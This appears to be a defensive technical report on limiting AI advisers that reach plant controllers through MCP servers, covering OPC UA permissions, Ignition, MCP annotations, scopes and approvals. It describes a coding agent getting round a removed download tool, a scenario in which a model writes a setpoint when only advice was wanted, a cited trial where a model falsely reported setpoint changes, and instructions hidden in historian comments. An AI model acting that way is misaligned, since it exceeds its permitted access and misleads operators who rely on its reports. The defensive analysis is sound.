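A coding agent may still be able to download to a controller after the download tool is removed from an MCP server, because the engineer's own ability to download remains. The agent could write a short Openness program, taking most of the code from Siemens' manual. TIA Portal would ask the person at the computer before letting the new program connect, giving them one chance to refuse. SIA A4 Studio also recommends using TiaCommander with Desktop Commander, which lets an assistant run commands and edit files across the whole computer. That combination is convenient for development but unsuitable for an assistant that is only meant to advise.

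A password on the PLC is a stronger barrier. The Openness manual describes a separate prompt for the write-access password, and a program that can't answer it can't download to a protected PLC. TIA Portal also offers an access level with no protection, so the owner has to check which level the PLC uses. The password must stay out of the MCP server's settings, the conversation and any file that the agent can read.

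For an adviser that doesn't need live values, the simplest arrangement is a copy of the project on a computer with no network route to the PLCs. The model can edit the copy freely, and nothing reaches the pumps unless someone carries the changes back. On the copy, TiaCommander's `find_callers` can still list every block that reads or writes a given tag. An engineer could use it to see what the PLC does when `Pump2.Command` changes, before deciding whether any wrapper should have permission to write to that tag.

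### Siemens' own agent

Siemens' *Working with AI and APIs* explains how to set up an MCP server that gives a model access to product documentation. The server cannot control TIA Portal, so an official Siemens MCP configuration on a computer doesn't necessarily mean that a model can edit PLC programs.

Siemens' Eigen Engineering Agent connects directly to TIA Portal and works on projects there. Siemens lists PLC programming, operator screens and device configuration among its tasks. The company launched it on 20 April 2026, after trials with more than 100 customers in 19 countries, and described it as a step from AI that makes suggestions to AI that completes engineering tasks (Siemens, 2026). The Siemens Xcelerator Community announced versions for TIA Portal V19, V20 and V21.

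Blockport's *Siemens launches Eigen AI for automated PLC and HMI engineering* reports that the agent presents its results for a person to review and approve. If the agent asks for approval before it changes the project, a colleague can't download an unapproved edit to the controller. If it asks afterwards, the engineer has to make sure that any rejected edit is removed from the project. A buyer should ask Siemens whether approval comes before or after the edit and whether the agent can start a download itself, and should ask again after updates. Motion and Mechatronics reports that Siemens announced two further capabilities on 17 June 2026, less than two months after the launch.

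## Read-only access enforced by the OPC UA server

An OPC UA server that gives the model's account only read permission can block writes from kukapay's program, which has no read-only mode. It can also block writes from a coding agent that finds the login and creates its own OPC UA client. But the owner has to configure these permissions, and some common defaults allow writes.

### Permissions on a node

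A variable's `AccessLevel` applies to everyone, and its `UserAccessLevel` applies to the user of the current session. According to the OPC Foundation's *5 Standard NodeClasses*, `UserAccessLevel` can restrict `AccessLevel` but never exceed it. Methods similarly have `Executable`, which shows whether the method can run at the moment, and `UserExecutable`, which shows whether this user may call it.

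An administrator can set finer rules in `RolePermissions`, an optional list on each node that specifies what each role may do, such as Browse, Read, Write or Call. A node without its own list uses the defaults of its namespace, the group of nodes it belongs to. Only administrators can read these lists, so an auditor who logs in with the wrapper's account sees at most the permissions of that account's roles.

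A client can read `UserAccessLevel` before it tries to write, but the write may still fail even if the attribute marks the variable as writable. Some OPC UA servers can't determine which values can be written on the equipment behind them. Under the standard, such a server should report the variable as readable and writable, pass on any write and return the resulting status code.

The unit of a measurement is often stored in a separate node, a property called `EngineeringUnits`. Making the tower level read-only doesn't by itself stop a model from changing its unit from "metres" to "centimetres", so the owner has to protect that node too. A restrictive default for the namespace would protect both nodes.

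### Roles

An OPC UA server assigns roles when a session opens. The OPC Foundation's *4.9 Roles* lets it base them on the user, the client application and the address that the client used to connect. The standard suggests nine roles, six of which matter most for an adviser:

| Role | Suggested permissions |
|---|---|
| Anonymous | Read the server's description of itself and its type definitions |
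| AuthenticatedUser | Browse and read nodes unrelated to security |
| Observer | Read live data and history |
| Operator | The same, plus write some live data and call some methods |
| Supervisor | Read live data and history, and call methods |
| Engineer | Read and write configuration data, read history, and call methods |

The Observer role suits a deployment in which the model only gives advice. The Supervisor role may sound as harmless, but it allows method calls, so a model with that role might be able to start a pump.

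OPC Labs' *OPC UA Well-Known Roles* criticises the table of suggestions because it doesn't define "live data" or "configuration data". One manufacturer could treat the stop level as live data, which an Operator may change, and another could treat it as configuration data, which is for the Engineer to change. Products may also lack these roles, since the OPC Foundation's *4.12 Roles* lets servers implement all, part or none of the role mechanism.

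### One setpoint and two accounts

Suppose the control engineer creates two accounts on the pumping station's OPC UA server. The MCP server logs in as `adviser`, which has the Observer role, and the SCADA system logs in as `operator1`, which has the Operator role. The stop level is 5 metres, and its node has these permissions:

| Role | Permissions on `Tower.StopLevel` |
|---|---|
| Anonymous | None |
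| AuthenticatedUser | Browse |
| Observer | Browse, Read |
| Operator | Browse, Read, Write |

Each account, starting from 5 metres, sends the same Write request:

```
nodeId:       ns=2;s=Tower.StopLevel
attributeId:  Value
value:        4.5
```

| Account | `UserAccessLevel` | Status code | Stop level afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| `adviser` | 1 (read) | `Bad_UserAccessDenied` | 5 metres |
| `operator1` | 3 (read and write) | `Good` | 4.5 metres |

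The wrapper has to check the status code for each node. In the OPC Foundation's *5.11.4 Write*, the reply has a header for the whole request and a list with one status code per node. The header of the reply to `adviser` can report success, because the server processed the request, even though the list contains the refusal. A wrapper that checks only the header would wrongly tell the model that the stop level is now 4.5 metres.

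A server can also report a successful write but store a different value. The OPC Foundation's *7.38.2 Common StatusCodes* includes `Good_Clamped`, which means that the server accepted the value but limited it. If `operator1` writes 50 metres, the server might store 5.5 and return this code. If a wrapper reduces every "Good" code to "success", the model would treat the level as 50.

If the engineer makes the node read-only for everyone by setting its `AccessLevel` to 1, writes from both accounts should return `Bad_NotWritable`. This code varies between products. In *Status code to return when writing the value of a read-only variable* (Lind, 2017), an OPC UA implementation returned `Bad_NotWritable`, but the test tool expected either `Good` or `Bad_WriteNotSupported`. Reading the node again after a test write is therefore safer than relying on the status code.

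### How the adviser could gain write access

An administrator can give `adviser` write access without changing that account. Suppose a new display logs in with its own account and can't change the stop level. The administrator fixes this by granting Write to the AuthenticatedUser role. `adviser` also has that role, so its next write returns `Good`.

This happens because the server adds up the permissions of all the session's roles. If any role allows the write, no other role can forbid it, and it goes ahead. Every session has the Anonymous role, even after a login, so granting Write to Anonymous gives it to everyone. Under the OPC Foundation's *4.3 RoleSet*, administrators can't change who belongs to these two roles, so the owner has to keep Write and Call out of those roles' permissions.

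An engineer could also put the password of `operator1` into the MCP server's settings, perhaps because it is the only login available. The standard can guard against this by making a role depend on the client application as well as the user. In the OPC Foundation's own example, a user named Joe can write a setpoint from the program at an operator station, but can only browse with a generic client. The server recognises the application by its certificate. kukapay's program has no certificate, so it could not write the setpoint even with Joe's password.

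Rules based on the address are weaker, and the OPC Foundation advises against using them alone unless the network restricts who can reach that address. A rule that grants permissions to connections from the server's own computer would also grant them to a wrapper installed there.

The same example has a user called Root, who can disable a device from the local computer. Unlike `root` in WinCC OA, this user can't write the setpoint from any computer, because none of Root's roles has that permission.

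### Two specifications that ask for the separation

The general standard makes roles optional, but some specifications for particular kinds of equipment require more. One, OPC 30142, covers remote I/O, the modules that connect sensors and actuators to a controller over a network. The OPC Foundation's *6.7 OPC UA for RIO Security*, a clause of that specification, requires a module's OPC UA server to accept writes and method calls only from sessions that use dedicated user accounts. The server must also have restricted accounts for clients that collect data or diagnose faults, and these accounts can read variables but can't write them or call methods. If the server supports the standard's roles, only a session with the Operator role may write variables or call methods.

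A wrapper that connects anonymously therefore can't write to a module that follows the specification. The rule also treats method calls and writes alike, which closes the gap left by IndustriConnect's tests. However, it doesn't prevent an installer from giving the MCP server the dedicated account's password, which also gives the model write access unless the wrapper blocks it.

OPC 30020, the specification for the subsea control stations that run oil and gas equipment on the seabed, describes a read-only setting for a whole server. These stations sometimes have to supply data to outside databases. For this purpose, the OPC Foundation's *D.2 Read Only Interface* recommends a configuration in which no user can write to any point and every method that could write appears as not executable. Leaving this configuration should require restarting the server.

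This would protect an advisory deployment better than a restricted account does, because even an operator's password can't be used to write through the interface. A restart also interrupts every connected client, so people are likely to notice the change. Operators still need a second interface to send commands, and the owner has to prevent the MCP server from connecting to it. The annex only recommends this arrangement and leaves the details to each project, so a buyer who wants it should put it in the contract.

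### Ignition's tags and the devices behind them

New tags in Ignition accept writes unless an engineer restricts them, according to a lesson from Inductive University, Inductive Automation's training site. The lesson confirms that a tag's Read Only setting blocks writes from scripts as well as people, so it should also stop an MCP tool. Anyone who can edit the tag in the Designer can turn the setting off, and the change takes effect immediately, even if the project isn't saved.

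The access setting on an Ignition tag is separate from that of the PLC's variable. In version 8.1, Ignition didn't copy the access level from the PLC's OPC UA server when an engineer created a tag. A motor temperature that the PLC published as read-only could therefore look writable in Ignition until someone tried to change it and got `Bad_NotWritable`.

That mismatch does little harm, but the opposite mismatch can be harmful. Suppose an engineer sets the stop level's tag to Read Only in Ignition, while the PLC's own OPC UA server still accepts writes to the variable. An auditor who checks Ignition would conclude that nobody can change the stop level, but a wrapper connected directly to the PLC could change it.

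Some products let the control engineer set the limit in the PLC program. In TwinCAT 3, Beckhoff's software for programming its PLCs, two lines above a variable make it visible through OPC UA and read-only:

```
{attribute 'OPC.UA.DA' := '1'}
{attribute 'OPC.UA.DA.Access' := '1'}
fMotor2Temp : REAL;
```

The OPC UA server then refuses writes to this variable, according to Beckhoff's *ReadOnly*. Removing the limit requires changing the PLC's configuration or program, which is harder than editing a wrapper's settings.

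### Ignition's own OPC UA server

Ignition also contains an OPC UA server, which gives other programs access to its devices and, if an administrator allows it, its tags. For years the server offered little control over what a client could do. In version 8.0, its roles had "no effect at all", according to a reply in the forum thread *Restrict OPC-UA Clients to Read Only*. In version 8.1, exposing tags was "pretty much all or nothing", according to a reply in *Ignition 8.1 OPC UA Hiding system tags from OPC UA clients*.

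Ignition 8.3 introduced role-based permissions and changed the defaults. According to Inductive Automation's *8.1 to 8.3 Upgrade Guide*, anonymous clients can now browse and read but no longer write or call methods. Clients that log in can do all four. These defaults apply to every device and tag group unless someone has set other permissions for it.

An adviser with a login therefore has more access by default than an anonymous one. A new installation rejects anonymous clients, and Inductive Automation's *Ignition's OPC UA Server* documents a ready-made account, `opcuauser`, with the password `password`. An engineer who copies these details into a wrapper would normally give it permission to write to the plant's devices. The exposure is limited by two other defaults, since the server accepts connections only from its own computer and doesn't offer Ignition's tags to OPC UA clients.

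For an advisory deployment, the owner can create a separate user and give its role only Browse and Read on the server's Permissions tab. But if Ignition adds together the permissions from a user's roles, as the standard describes, the new user can still write until the owner also removes Write and Call from the permissions that every logged-in user has.

In the forum thread *Anonymous client write access*, a user reports running into the new default while connecting a Python program. The program could read a tag without logging in, but its writes failed with `BadUserAccessDenied`, although the tag itself allowed anyone to write. The user then enabled anonymous writes in the server's Permissions tab, which was reasonable for a development system. On a production gateway, the same change would give write access to every anonymous client that can connect, including any OPC UA wrapper.

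The new defaults don't restrict Ignition's own connections to other manufacturers' servers. A forum reply in *Upgrade from 8.1 to 8.3* confirms that these connections can still write after the upgrade. A model that changes a tag through the MCP module can therefore still reach a PLC through them.

### How owners configure OPC UA servers

In *Easing the Conscience with OPC UA* (2020), Dahlmanns, Lohmöller and colleagues scanned the internet weekly for OPC UA servers over seven months. Their last scan, in August 2020, found 1,114 servers, not counting those that only list the addresses of others. They could open an anonymous session on 493 of them (44%) and judged that at least 295 of these belonged to production systems.

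They then looked at what an anonymous user could do on the 493 servers:

- On 90% of them, the user could read more than 97% of the nodes.
- On 33%, the user could write to more than a tenth of the nodes. One writable variable was called `rSetFillLevel`.
- On 61%, the user could call more than 86% of the methods. None of the method names suggested a direct effect on a machine, but some methods could change the server's configuration.

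The study is the best available evidence on write permissions, but it may overstate how many nodes are writable. Dahlmanns and colleagues read each node's access rights but never tried to write, to avoid disturbing the equipment. A server that cannot determine whether a value is writable should report it as writable, so some of these nodes might have rejected a write.

Encryption didn't guarantee access control either. Of the servers that offered anonymous access, 71 required a secure connection. Such a server protects the traffic from outsiders but still lets clients connect without identifying themselves.

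Newer data show no sign of improvement. Pinto's *OPC UA Exposure Snapshot* reports that the security company Bitsight found 14,220 exposed devices between June 2024 and June 2025, and that 7,358 of them (52%) allowed anonymous access. The larger total doesn't show how much exposure has grown, because Bitsight counted devices over a year and the earlier figure comes from one scan. Some of the devices Bitsight counted may also be research systems or decoys for attackers. Pinto didn't measure write permissions.

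Bitsight also checked whether the servers with anonymous access had auditing turned on, which records events such as logins and configuration changes. Only 5% reported that it was on, 61% reported that it was off, and the rest returned no value. On most of these servers, an owner investigating a model's misuse of an anonymous session would probably have to look for evidence outside the server's audit records.

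Servers on the public internet are probably less carefully configured than those inside a plant's network, so these percentages don't apply directly to a typical factory. But they show that an owner can't assume a server will refuse anonymous writes. Several of the small OPC UA wrappers connect anonymously by default, so on a permissive server they would get write access without a password.

### Adsify's separate policy for writing

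Adsify, a program that connects Beckhoff PLCs to web applications, checks permissions in the wrapper but can apply different permissions to each caller. Its MCP server is off by default. When enabled, it offers ten tools, according to Adsify's *MCP Server*. Nine of them read values, search for variables or report equipment status, and require the `ReadAccess` policy. The tenth, `write_variable`, also requires `WriteAccess`.

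In production, each caller sends a signed token that determines which policies Adsify applies. An owner can give the adviser a token with `ReadAccess` only, while a control engineer uses the same MCP server with a token that also allows writing. WinCC OA's MCP server uses a single shared token, so it can't give the two callers different permissions.

The protection depends on the `Authority` setting, which normally identifies the service that issues the tokens. In development mode, Adsify skips authentication if `Authority` is not set. Any caller can then presumably use `write_variable` without a token, since Adsify has no caller identity to check against the write policy.

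This is convenient on a developer's laptop, but the setting could easily stay blank when the program moves to a plant. Adsify's documentation describes development mode as "no Authority configured", so a missing setting may be enough to turn authentication off. The sample command for Claude Code also contains no token, so it works in development mode and fails in production. Someone who copies it might "fix" the failure by removing the `Authority`. An owner can check by calling `read_variable` without a token, which should fail, and then trying `write_variable` on a test PLC with the adviser's token.

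OPC UA permissions may not provide a second barrier against writes from Adsify. Its name suggests that it uses ADS, Beckhoff's own protocol, to reach the PLC. If so, the two lines that make `fMotor2Temp` read-only for OPC UA clients wouldn't stop Adsify from writing to it, and the owner would have to restrict the ADS connection separately. A key switch on the PLC, if there is one, usually prevents only program changes.

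### What CISA and its partners recommend

In December 2025, CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and seven partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, voluntary guidance for owners of critical infrastructure. It recommends sending data out of the control network to the AI system, so that the system doesn't need permanent access to that network.

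At the pumping station, a program inside the control network could copy the tower level and motor temperatures every minute to an outside database, which the model would read. Wrappers such as kukapay's instead stay connected to the OPC UA server, so an administrator's later mistake could give a read-only account write access. The database copy has no such connection to the pumps, but it contains only the variables the program sends, so an engineer who wants to ask about another variable has to add it first.

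For data sent on to a business network, the guidance recommends one-way transfer and intermediate storage with an audit trail. A one-way gateway, hardware that passes data only outwards, can enforce the one-way transfer even if someone has an administrator's password.

CISA and its partners also want logs to identify the AI system separately from people and ordinary machines. A dedicated account such as `adviser` does this on an OPC UA server. If the wrapper uses an operator's login instead, the model's actions and the operator's appear under the same name in the log. Even a dedicated account doesn't identify the person who asked the question, so the owner would also need records from the MCP client or wrapper.

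If a system only makes recommendations, the guidance suggests putting each one through the plant's existing process for approving changes. It advises owners to limit how much AI controls equipment without a person involved, because a problem can grow before operators notice it. It states that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

One of its examples is a maintenance system with read-only access to plant data. The agencies still recommend logging all the system's inputs and outputs, monitoring its results for anomalies and testing it regularly for weaknesses. These measures would help with the false reports in the trial by Joo and Kim, where a model described setpoint changes it hadn't made.

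Read-only access can still cause harm by disclosing sensitive data. Under the guidance, owners should protect engineering data such as network diagrams and control logic, which remain useful to attackers for years, and avoid sharing sensitive data with models hosted by outside companies. An adviser that sends a TIA Portal project to a cloud model may disclose such data without changing anything in the plant.

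OPC UA permissions can limit reading as well as writing, and the OPC Foundation recommends giving users only the information they need for their work. The pumping station's engineer could let `adviser` read the tower level, the motor temperatures and the stop level, and deny it Browse and Read on everything else. The model would have enough data to answer questions about the pumps, but it couldn't use the browsing tool to map the rest of the station.

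## What MCP itself enforces, and what surveys of MCP servers found

MCP doesn't distinguish reads from writes, whereas an OPC UA server can refuse a request because it is a write. An MCP client sends a `tools/call` request both to read the tower level and to start a pump, and only the tool's name and arguments differ. The Model Context Protocol specification requires servers to have "proper access controls", check their inputs and limit the rate of calls. But it doesn't define proper access controls, and clients can use kukapay's program even though it has none.

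MCP only recommends approval prompts, so a client that never asks the user can still conform. Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025), the overview of the previous version, says clients "must" get the user's consent before running any tool, but the word is in lower case and is binding only in capitals. The overview also says that MCP can't enforce consent.

SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* describes the July 2026 release as moving critical security duties from the protocol to developers and operators. Developers and operators were already responsible for consent to tool calls.

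### Four hints and their defaults

The closest thing MCP has to a label for reading and writing is the annotation. Since March 2025, a developer has been able to attach four true-or-false hints to each tool. A blog post from Model Context Protocol (2026) gives their meanings and defaults:

| Hint | Meaning when true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | false |
| `destructiveHint` | A change may destroy something, not just add to it | true |
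| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | false |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside systems | true |

Under these cautious defaults, a tool without annotations counts as one that may do damage. Because kukapay's program has no annotations, a client that follows the defaults would show the same warning before reading the tower level as before changing the stop level. A person who sees that warning twenty times a day will probably stop reading it. The developer could fix this by setting `readOnlyHint` to true on the three reading tools.

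Some clients use the hints to decide when to ask the user for approval. *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Vaughan, 2026) describes the rules for Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent. A read-only tool may run without approval, and a destructive one always needs it. For other tools, whether approval is needed depends on whether the tool reaches outside systems and on the user's approval policy.

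The hints suit files and databases better than pumps. Deleting an hour of motor temperatures is clearly destructive, but a developer could reasonably set `destructiveHint` to false for starting pump 2 because it deletes nothing, even though running the pump against a closed valve can wreck it. `idempotentHint` has a similar problem, since writing `START` to a command variable twice looks harmless but starts a second run on some machines. For plant equipment, a developer should leave both hints at their defaults unless a control engineer has checked what the PLC does.

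A Model Context Protocol interest group is considering annotations that a program would evaluate at call time. These could help with tools such as TiaCommander's `download_upload`, where one annotation has to cover both uploads and downloads.

### Why a client can't rely on a hint

The developer of an MCP server writes its annotations, and the client cannot check them. A tool marked read-only can still write, whether the developer lied or made a mistake. In a plant, mistakes are probably more common. For example, a developer might mark a historian's batch tool as read-only, forgetting that a batch request can contain writes.

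This is why *Class ToolAnnotations*, the Model Context Protocol's documentation for one of its programming libraries, states that clients should never base decisions about using a tool on annotations from unknown servers.

Each client decides which servers to trust. According to the Model Context Protocol blog post, most clients treat installation as the sign of trust. If an engineer installs an unfamiliar OPC UA wrapper just to see what it does, the client may then use the wrapper's annotations to help decide which calls need approval.

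During the original review, MCP's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. The blog post recommends using hints for prompts and warnings, and relying on controls such as network rules for guarantees. At the pumping station, the client could use a hint to decide whether to show a warning, while the account's permissions determine whether a write succeeds.

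An owner can test a wrapper's read-only annotations by connecting it to a test OPC UA server, calling every tool marked read-only with a range of arguments, and recording the requests that arrive. If any request is a Write, Call or HistoryUpdate, the owner should examine the tool that caused it before trusting its label.

The blog post also reports that, as of March 2026, no MCP client let users filter tools by annotation, so an owner couldn't tell a client to offer only read-only tools. The nearest equivalent was a read-only mode in GitHub's own product, which about 17% of users had turned on. The figure suggests that an opt-in read-only mode protects few people. The share might be higher among plant owners, though, because many of GitHub's users want an assistant to change their code.

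### Scopes over HTTP

For MCP servers that clients reach over HTTP, the specification defines optional permissions based on OAuth, a common standard for delegated logins. A separate authorisation server issues the client a token that carries named permissions called scopes. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) uses `files:read` and `files:write` as examples. The pumping station could have `station:read` and `station:write`.

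An MCP server can use the scopes to decide which tools to list and which calls to accept. It can't vary the list by connection for callers with the same permissions, so an operator and an engineer who should have different tools need different credentials.

Scopes come closer to a real separation than annotations do, because the MCP server can refuse a call. However, the recommended response to a refusal is to ask for more access:

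1. The client calls `write_node` with a token that has only `station:read`.
2. The MCP server refuses and names the missing scope, `station:write`.
3. The client asks the authorisation server for a new token with both scopes.
4. The authorisation server asks the user if its rules call for that, and then issues the token or refuses.
5. If the client gets the token, it repeats the call.

This is sensible for office software, where people often need a permission they didn't request at first. In an advisory deployment, a blocked write can lead to an operator being asked to approve write access during a busy shift. The owner should configure the authorisation server so that the adviser's users can't obtain `station:write`, even if they approve the request.

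A client can also get write access at the first login. If the MCP server doesn't specify which scope it needs, the client requests every scope on the server's published list. Under the specification, that list is meant to contain only the scopes that basic use requires, but a developer might add `station:write` for completeness.

A client may send an MCP server only tokens from that server's own authorisation server, so the wrapper needs a separate login for the OPC UA server or historian. The token limits what the caller may do, but it doesn't restrict that login. If the login is `operator1` and the wrapper fails to check the token's scope, a write goes through even when the token doesn't permit it.

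The July 2026 release also gives network administrators a new way to block writes. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists two headers that HTTP requests must now carry, `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name`. A proxy in front of the MCP server could use them to reject calls to `write_node` without reading the rest of the message. A developer can also have clients copy an argument into a header, which would let the proxy tell a download from an upload. This works for text, whole numbers and true-or-false values but not for decimals, so the proxy couldn't check a stop level of 4.5 metres this way. The MCP server must also reject requests whose headers don't match their contents. Otherwise, a caller could get a blocked call past the proxy by putting a harmless tool name in the header.

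None of this applies to an MCP server that the client starts on the same computer. Under the specification, such servers should not use the authorisation system and should take their credentials from the environment (the settings the program starts with). Many of the small OPC UA wrappers and indyiq-pi-mcp run this way. Their users have no scopes, and anyone who can start the program can use every tool it offers.

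### When the tool list changes

An MCP server can notify clients when its list of tools changes. The notice doesn't include the changes, so the client has to fetch the list again to find them.

Since July 2026, clients have had to request these notices, because Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026) forbids an MCP server to send any kind of notice that the client hasn't requested. If the connection to a local MCP server breaks, the client has to request them again. Clients may also keep a copy of the list for a time the server suggests (five minutes in the specification's example). Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) announced a gradual rollout of the new version across Claude products, so an owner may find clients that follow different rules.

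An MCP server's list of tools can grow in the middle of a conversation. The documentation for Model Context Protocol's Python library has an example in which calling one tool, `enable_reports`, adds another, `sprint_report`. The server then sends a notice that the list has changed, and a client that requested such notices fetches the longer list. A plant's MCP server that worked the same way could start with tools for reading and add `write_node` later without a restart.

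The notice of a changed tool list goes to the client software, and the specification doesn't require the client to alert the user. It recommends an interface that makes clear which tools the model has, but a new entry in a long menu is easy to miss. If an existing tool's behavior changes, for example because someone adds a line to an Ignition script, the server needn't send a notice, because the list stays the same.

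To detect changes, an owner can save the complete tool list, including descriptions and argument schemas, and compare it with a fresh copy every day. The specification recommends that servers return tools in a consistent order, which makes this comparison easy to automate. The comparison would detect a new tool or argument, but not a change to the code that runs when an existing tool is called.

### What "Always allow" covers

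MCP doesn't define an "Always allow" option, so each client's developer decides what it covers and how long it lasts. Many clients apply it to every call to a tool, whatever the arguments.

At the pumping station, an engineer might choose "Always allow" after seeing `write_node` lower the stop level from 5 metres to 4.5. The next call could write `START` to `Pump2.Command` without an approval prompt. The engineer was thinking of one setpoint but approved writes to any node that the wrapper's account can change.

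The engineer's approval may also remain in force after the tool changes. Schneider's *Why MCP security is different* cites a 2025 finding by Elastic Security Labs that most clients don't ask for approval again when a tool's description changes. An MCP server on someone else's computer can change its descriptions at any time, whereas a local one normally changes only when its user installs an update.

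Approvals may also pass between people. If the client stores them under a Windows account that the control room shares, the day shift's approvals also apply to the night shift. An owner can check how a client behaves by approving a harmless test tool, changing its description, and then calling it again from a new conversation. If the client doesn't ask for approval again, "Always allow" should stay off for any tool that can write.

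### Two MCP servers in one conversation

An application can connect to several MCP servers at once. Model Context Protocol specifies that the application creates a separate connection to each, and that no MCP server should be able to "see into" another. But the application gives the model the tools from all of these servers together, so the model can pass a value from one MCP server as an argument to another's tool.

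Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, found that 65 of the 341 clients they examined (19.1%) could connect to more than one MCP server. The study counted client programs, not users, so it doesn't show how many people have such a client.

Tool names only have to be unique within one MCP server. An engineer who runs two copies of the same OPC UA wrapper, one for a simulator and one for the plant, gets two identical sets of tools. The specification recommends that clients tell them apart, for example by adding a prefix to the tool names, and warns that the name a server reports for itself may not be unique. If the client confuses the two sets, a write meant for the simulator could go to the plant, or an approval for one could apply to the other.

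A more ordinary problem begins with a correctly configured adviser. At the pumping station, Claude Desktop runs on a control-room computer with one MCP server, which reads from the historian. The server's tools are all read-only, and its historian account can't write. Operators have used this setup for months to ask about tower levels and motor temperatures.

An engineer then tests whether the model can adjust the stop level through OPC UA. The engineer adds a local OPC UA wrapper with `read_node` and `write_node`, gives it the `operator1` login, and chooses "Always allow" after the first few prompts. The test goes well, and the engineer leaves the wrapper connected.

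Three weeks later, an operator types, "The tower nearly overflowed on Sunday. Can you sort out the stop level?" The operator expects a recommendation, because the assistant has only ever given recommendations. The model fetches a month of tower levels from the historian, chooses a stop level of 4.5 metres, and sets it by calling `write_node`.

| Component | What it receives | Would it raise an alarm? |
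|---|---|---|
| Historian MCP server | Requests for tower levels | No, it has no information about the other server |
| OPC UA MCP server | A valid call to `write_node` | No |
| MCP client | Both tool lists and every call | Only through its approval prompt, which the engineer turned off |
| OPC UA server | A permitted write from `operator1` | No, though it may log the write |
| Historian | The new stop level, if it records that value | No, unless someone has set an alert |
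| Firewall | A connection from the computer to the OPC UA server | Only if its rules cover that connection |

MCP's notice of a changed tool list wouldn't help, because the engineer added a new server and neither server's list changed. The annotations could all be accurate, with `readOnlyHint` true on the historian's tools and `destructiveHint` true on `write_node`. OAuth scopes don't apply to the local wrapper.

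The client is the only MCP component that has the tool lists from both before and after a change, so only the client could warn that a set of read-only tools now includes one that writes. MCP doesn't require this warning. The operator may learn of the change from the model's reply, but that comes after the write, and Joo and Kim's trial showed that such replies can be wrong.

The blog post on annotations argues that risk depends on the whole session rather than on any single server. It focuses mainly on data theft, which becomes possible when a model has private data, text from an untrusted source and a way to send information out. In a plant, an instruction hidden in a historian comment could also lead the model to change how the pumps run if `write_node` is available.

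The engineer could have prevented this by running the test under a separate Windows account with its own client settings. Using the `adviser` login for the wrapper would also have stopped the write, but would have defeated the purpose of the test.

### What the surveys counted

Two surveys describe MCP servers in general. In September 2025, Guo and colleagues collected 17,630 entries from six online directories over 14 days. They removed more than half as invalid or of little value (placeholders, inactive copies and projects without working code), which left 8,060 MCP servers and 341 clients.

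Guo and colleagues report that 40.9% of the valid servers had been updated within 90 days and that 21.9% had been inactive for over a year. The second figure is odd because MCP was only ten months old. Some of those entries may be older projects that added little or nothing for MCP, or the dates may be unreliable. They also found that 11.2% of the servers contained code that might call sensitive functions, most often ones related to authentication.

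To find MCP servers running on the public internet, Padilla gathered addresses from eleven sources, including directories, certificate records and internet-wide scans, and sent each address an MCP request to see whether it answered. Four runs between 15 and 24 July 2026 confirmed 640 different servers, of which Padilla could test 414. A scan by the company Censys in May had found about 21,000 MCP addresses, so the sample is a small part of the total.

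Of the 414 tested servers, 380 (91.8%) didn't use OAuth. In the discussion, Padilla calls them unauthenticated, but some required another credential, such as a fixed token or an API key. Only the third run included a count of servers that let anyone call their tools without a credential. The count was 106 of 464 servers, or about 23%, which is the better estimate of how many were open to everyone.

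Both percentages could be too high for internet-facing servers as a whole. Padilla did not test servers that rejected all requests, and servers with strict logins are more likely to do that. But Padilla cites a larger survey by Zhou and colleagues, which also found that most of the 7,973 remote servers it covered lacked OAuth.

The tests found 68 vulnerabilities serious enough to report, mostly in how servers handled input from callers. Across all 640 servers, Padilla also counted 687 tools that run operating-system commands and require no login. An owner should treat these as write tools, like the Ignition tools that run any script.

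The population also changed quickly. Of the 464 servers in the third run, 193 (41.6%) were gone three days later. Many were probably temporary deployments, like the one an engineer would create by following mwieczorkiewicz's quick-start instructions and opening a public tunnel for an afternoon. A scan every three days would probably miss such a short-lived server.

Neither survey was designed to measure what a plant owner most needs to know. Padilla doesn't break down the results by industry or name any industrial servers, and none of the ten categories of weakness covers annotations that contradict a tool's behaviour. Padilla also cites a study of 67,057 directory entries by Li and Gao, who sorted tools by how safe their definitions looked. They never contacted a running server, so their results can't show whether the definitions were accurate.

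### Servers inside plants

An internet scan can't find MCP servers that run on an engineer's laptop and communicate only with a client on the same machine, and it can't reach servers behind a plant's firewall. Padilla excluded the local servers for that reason and notes that they may be the majority. The 23% figure for servers without credentials is therefore weak evidence about factories. The share could be higher inside a plant, because local servers usually have no login, but fewer people can reach them.

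Directories of MCP servers list software that anyone can install, including several of the OPC UA wrappers, but don't show whether a plant runs it. Even a reliable count of installations wouldn't show which account a wrapper uses or whether its write switch is on. Private servers, such as the one Mitsubishi Heavy Industries built for its turbine fleet, don't normally appear in directories.

Researchers would need access to the plants to find out how many advisory deployments can write. They could collect the tool lists, account permissions and client settings from a sample of sites, then try a harmless write on a test node at each.
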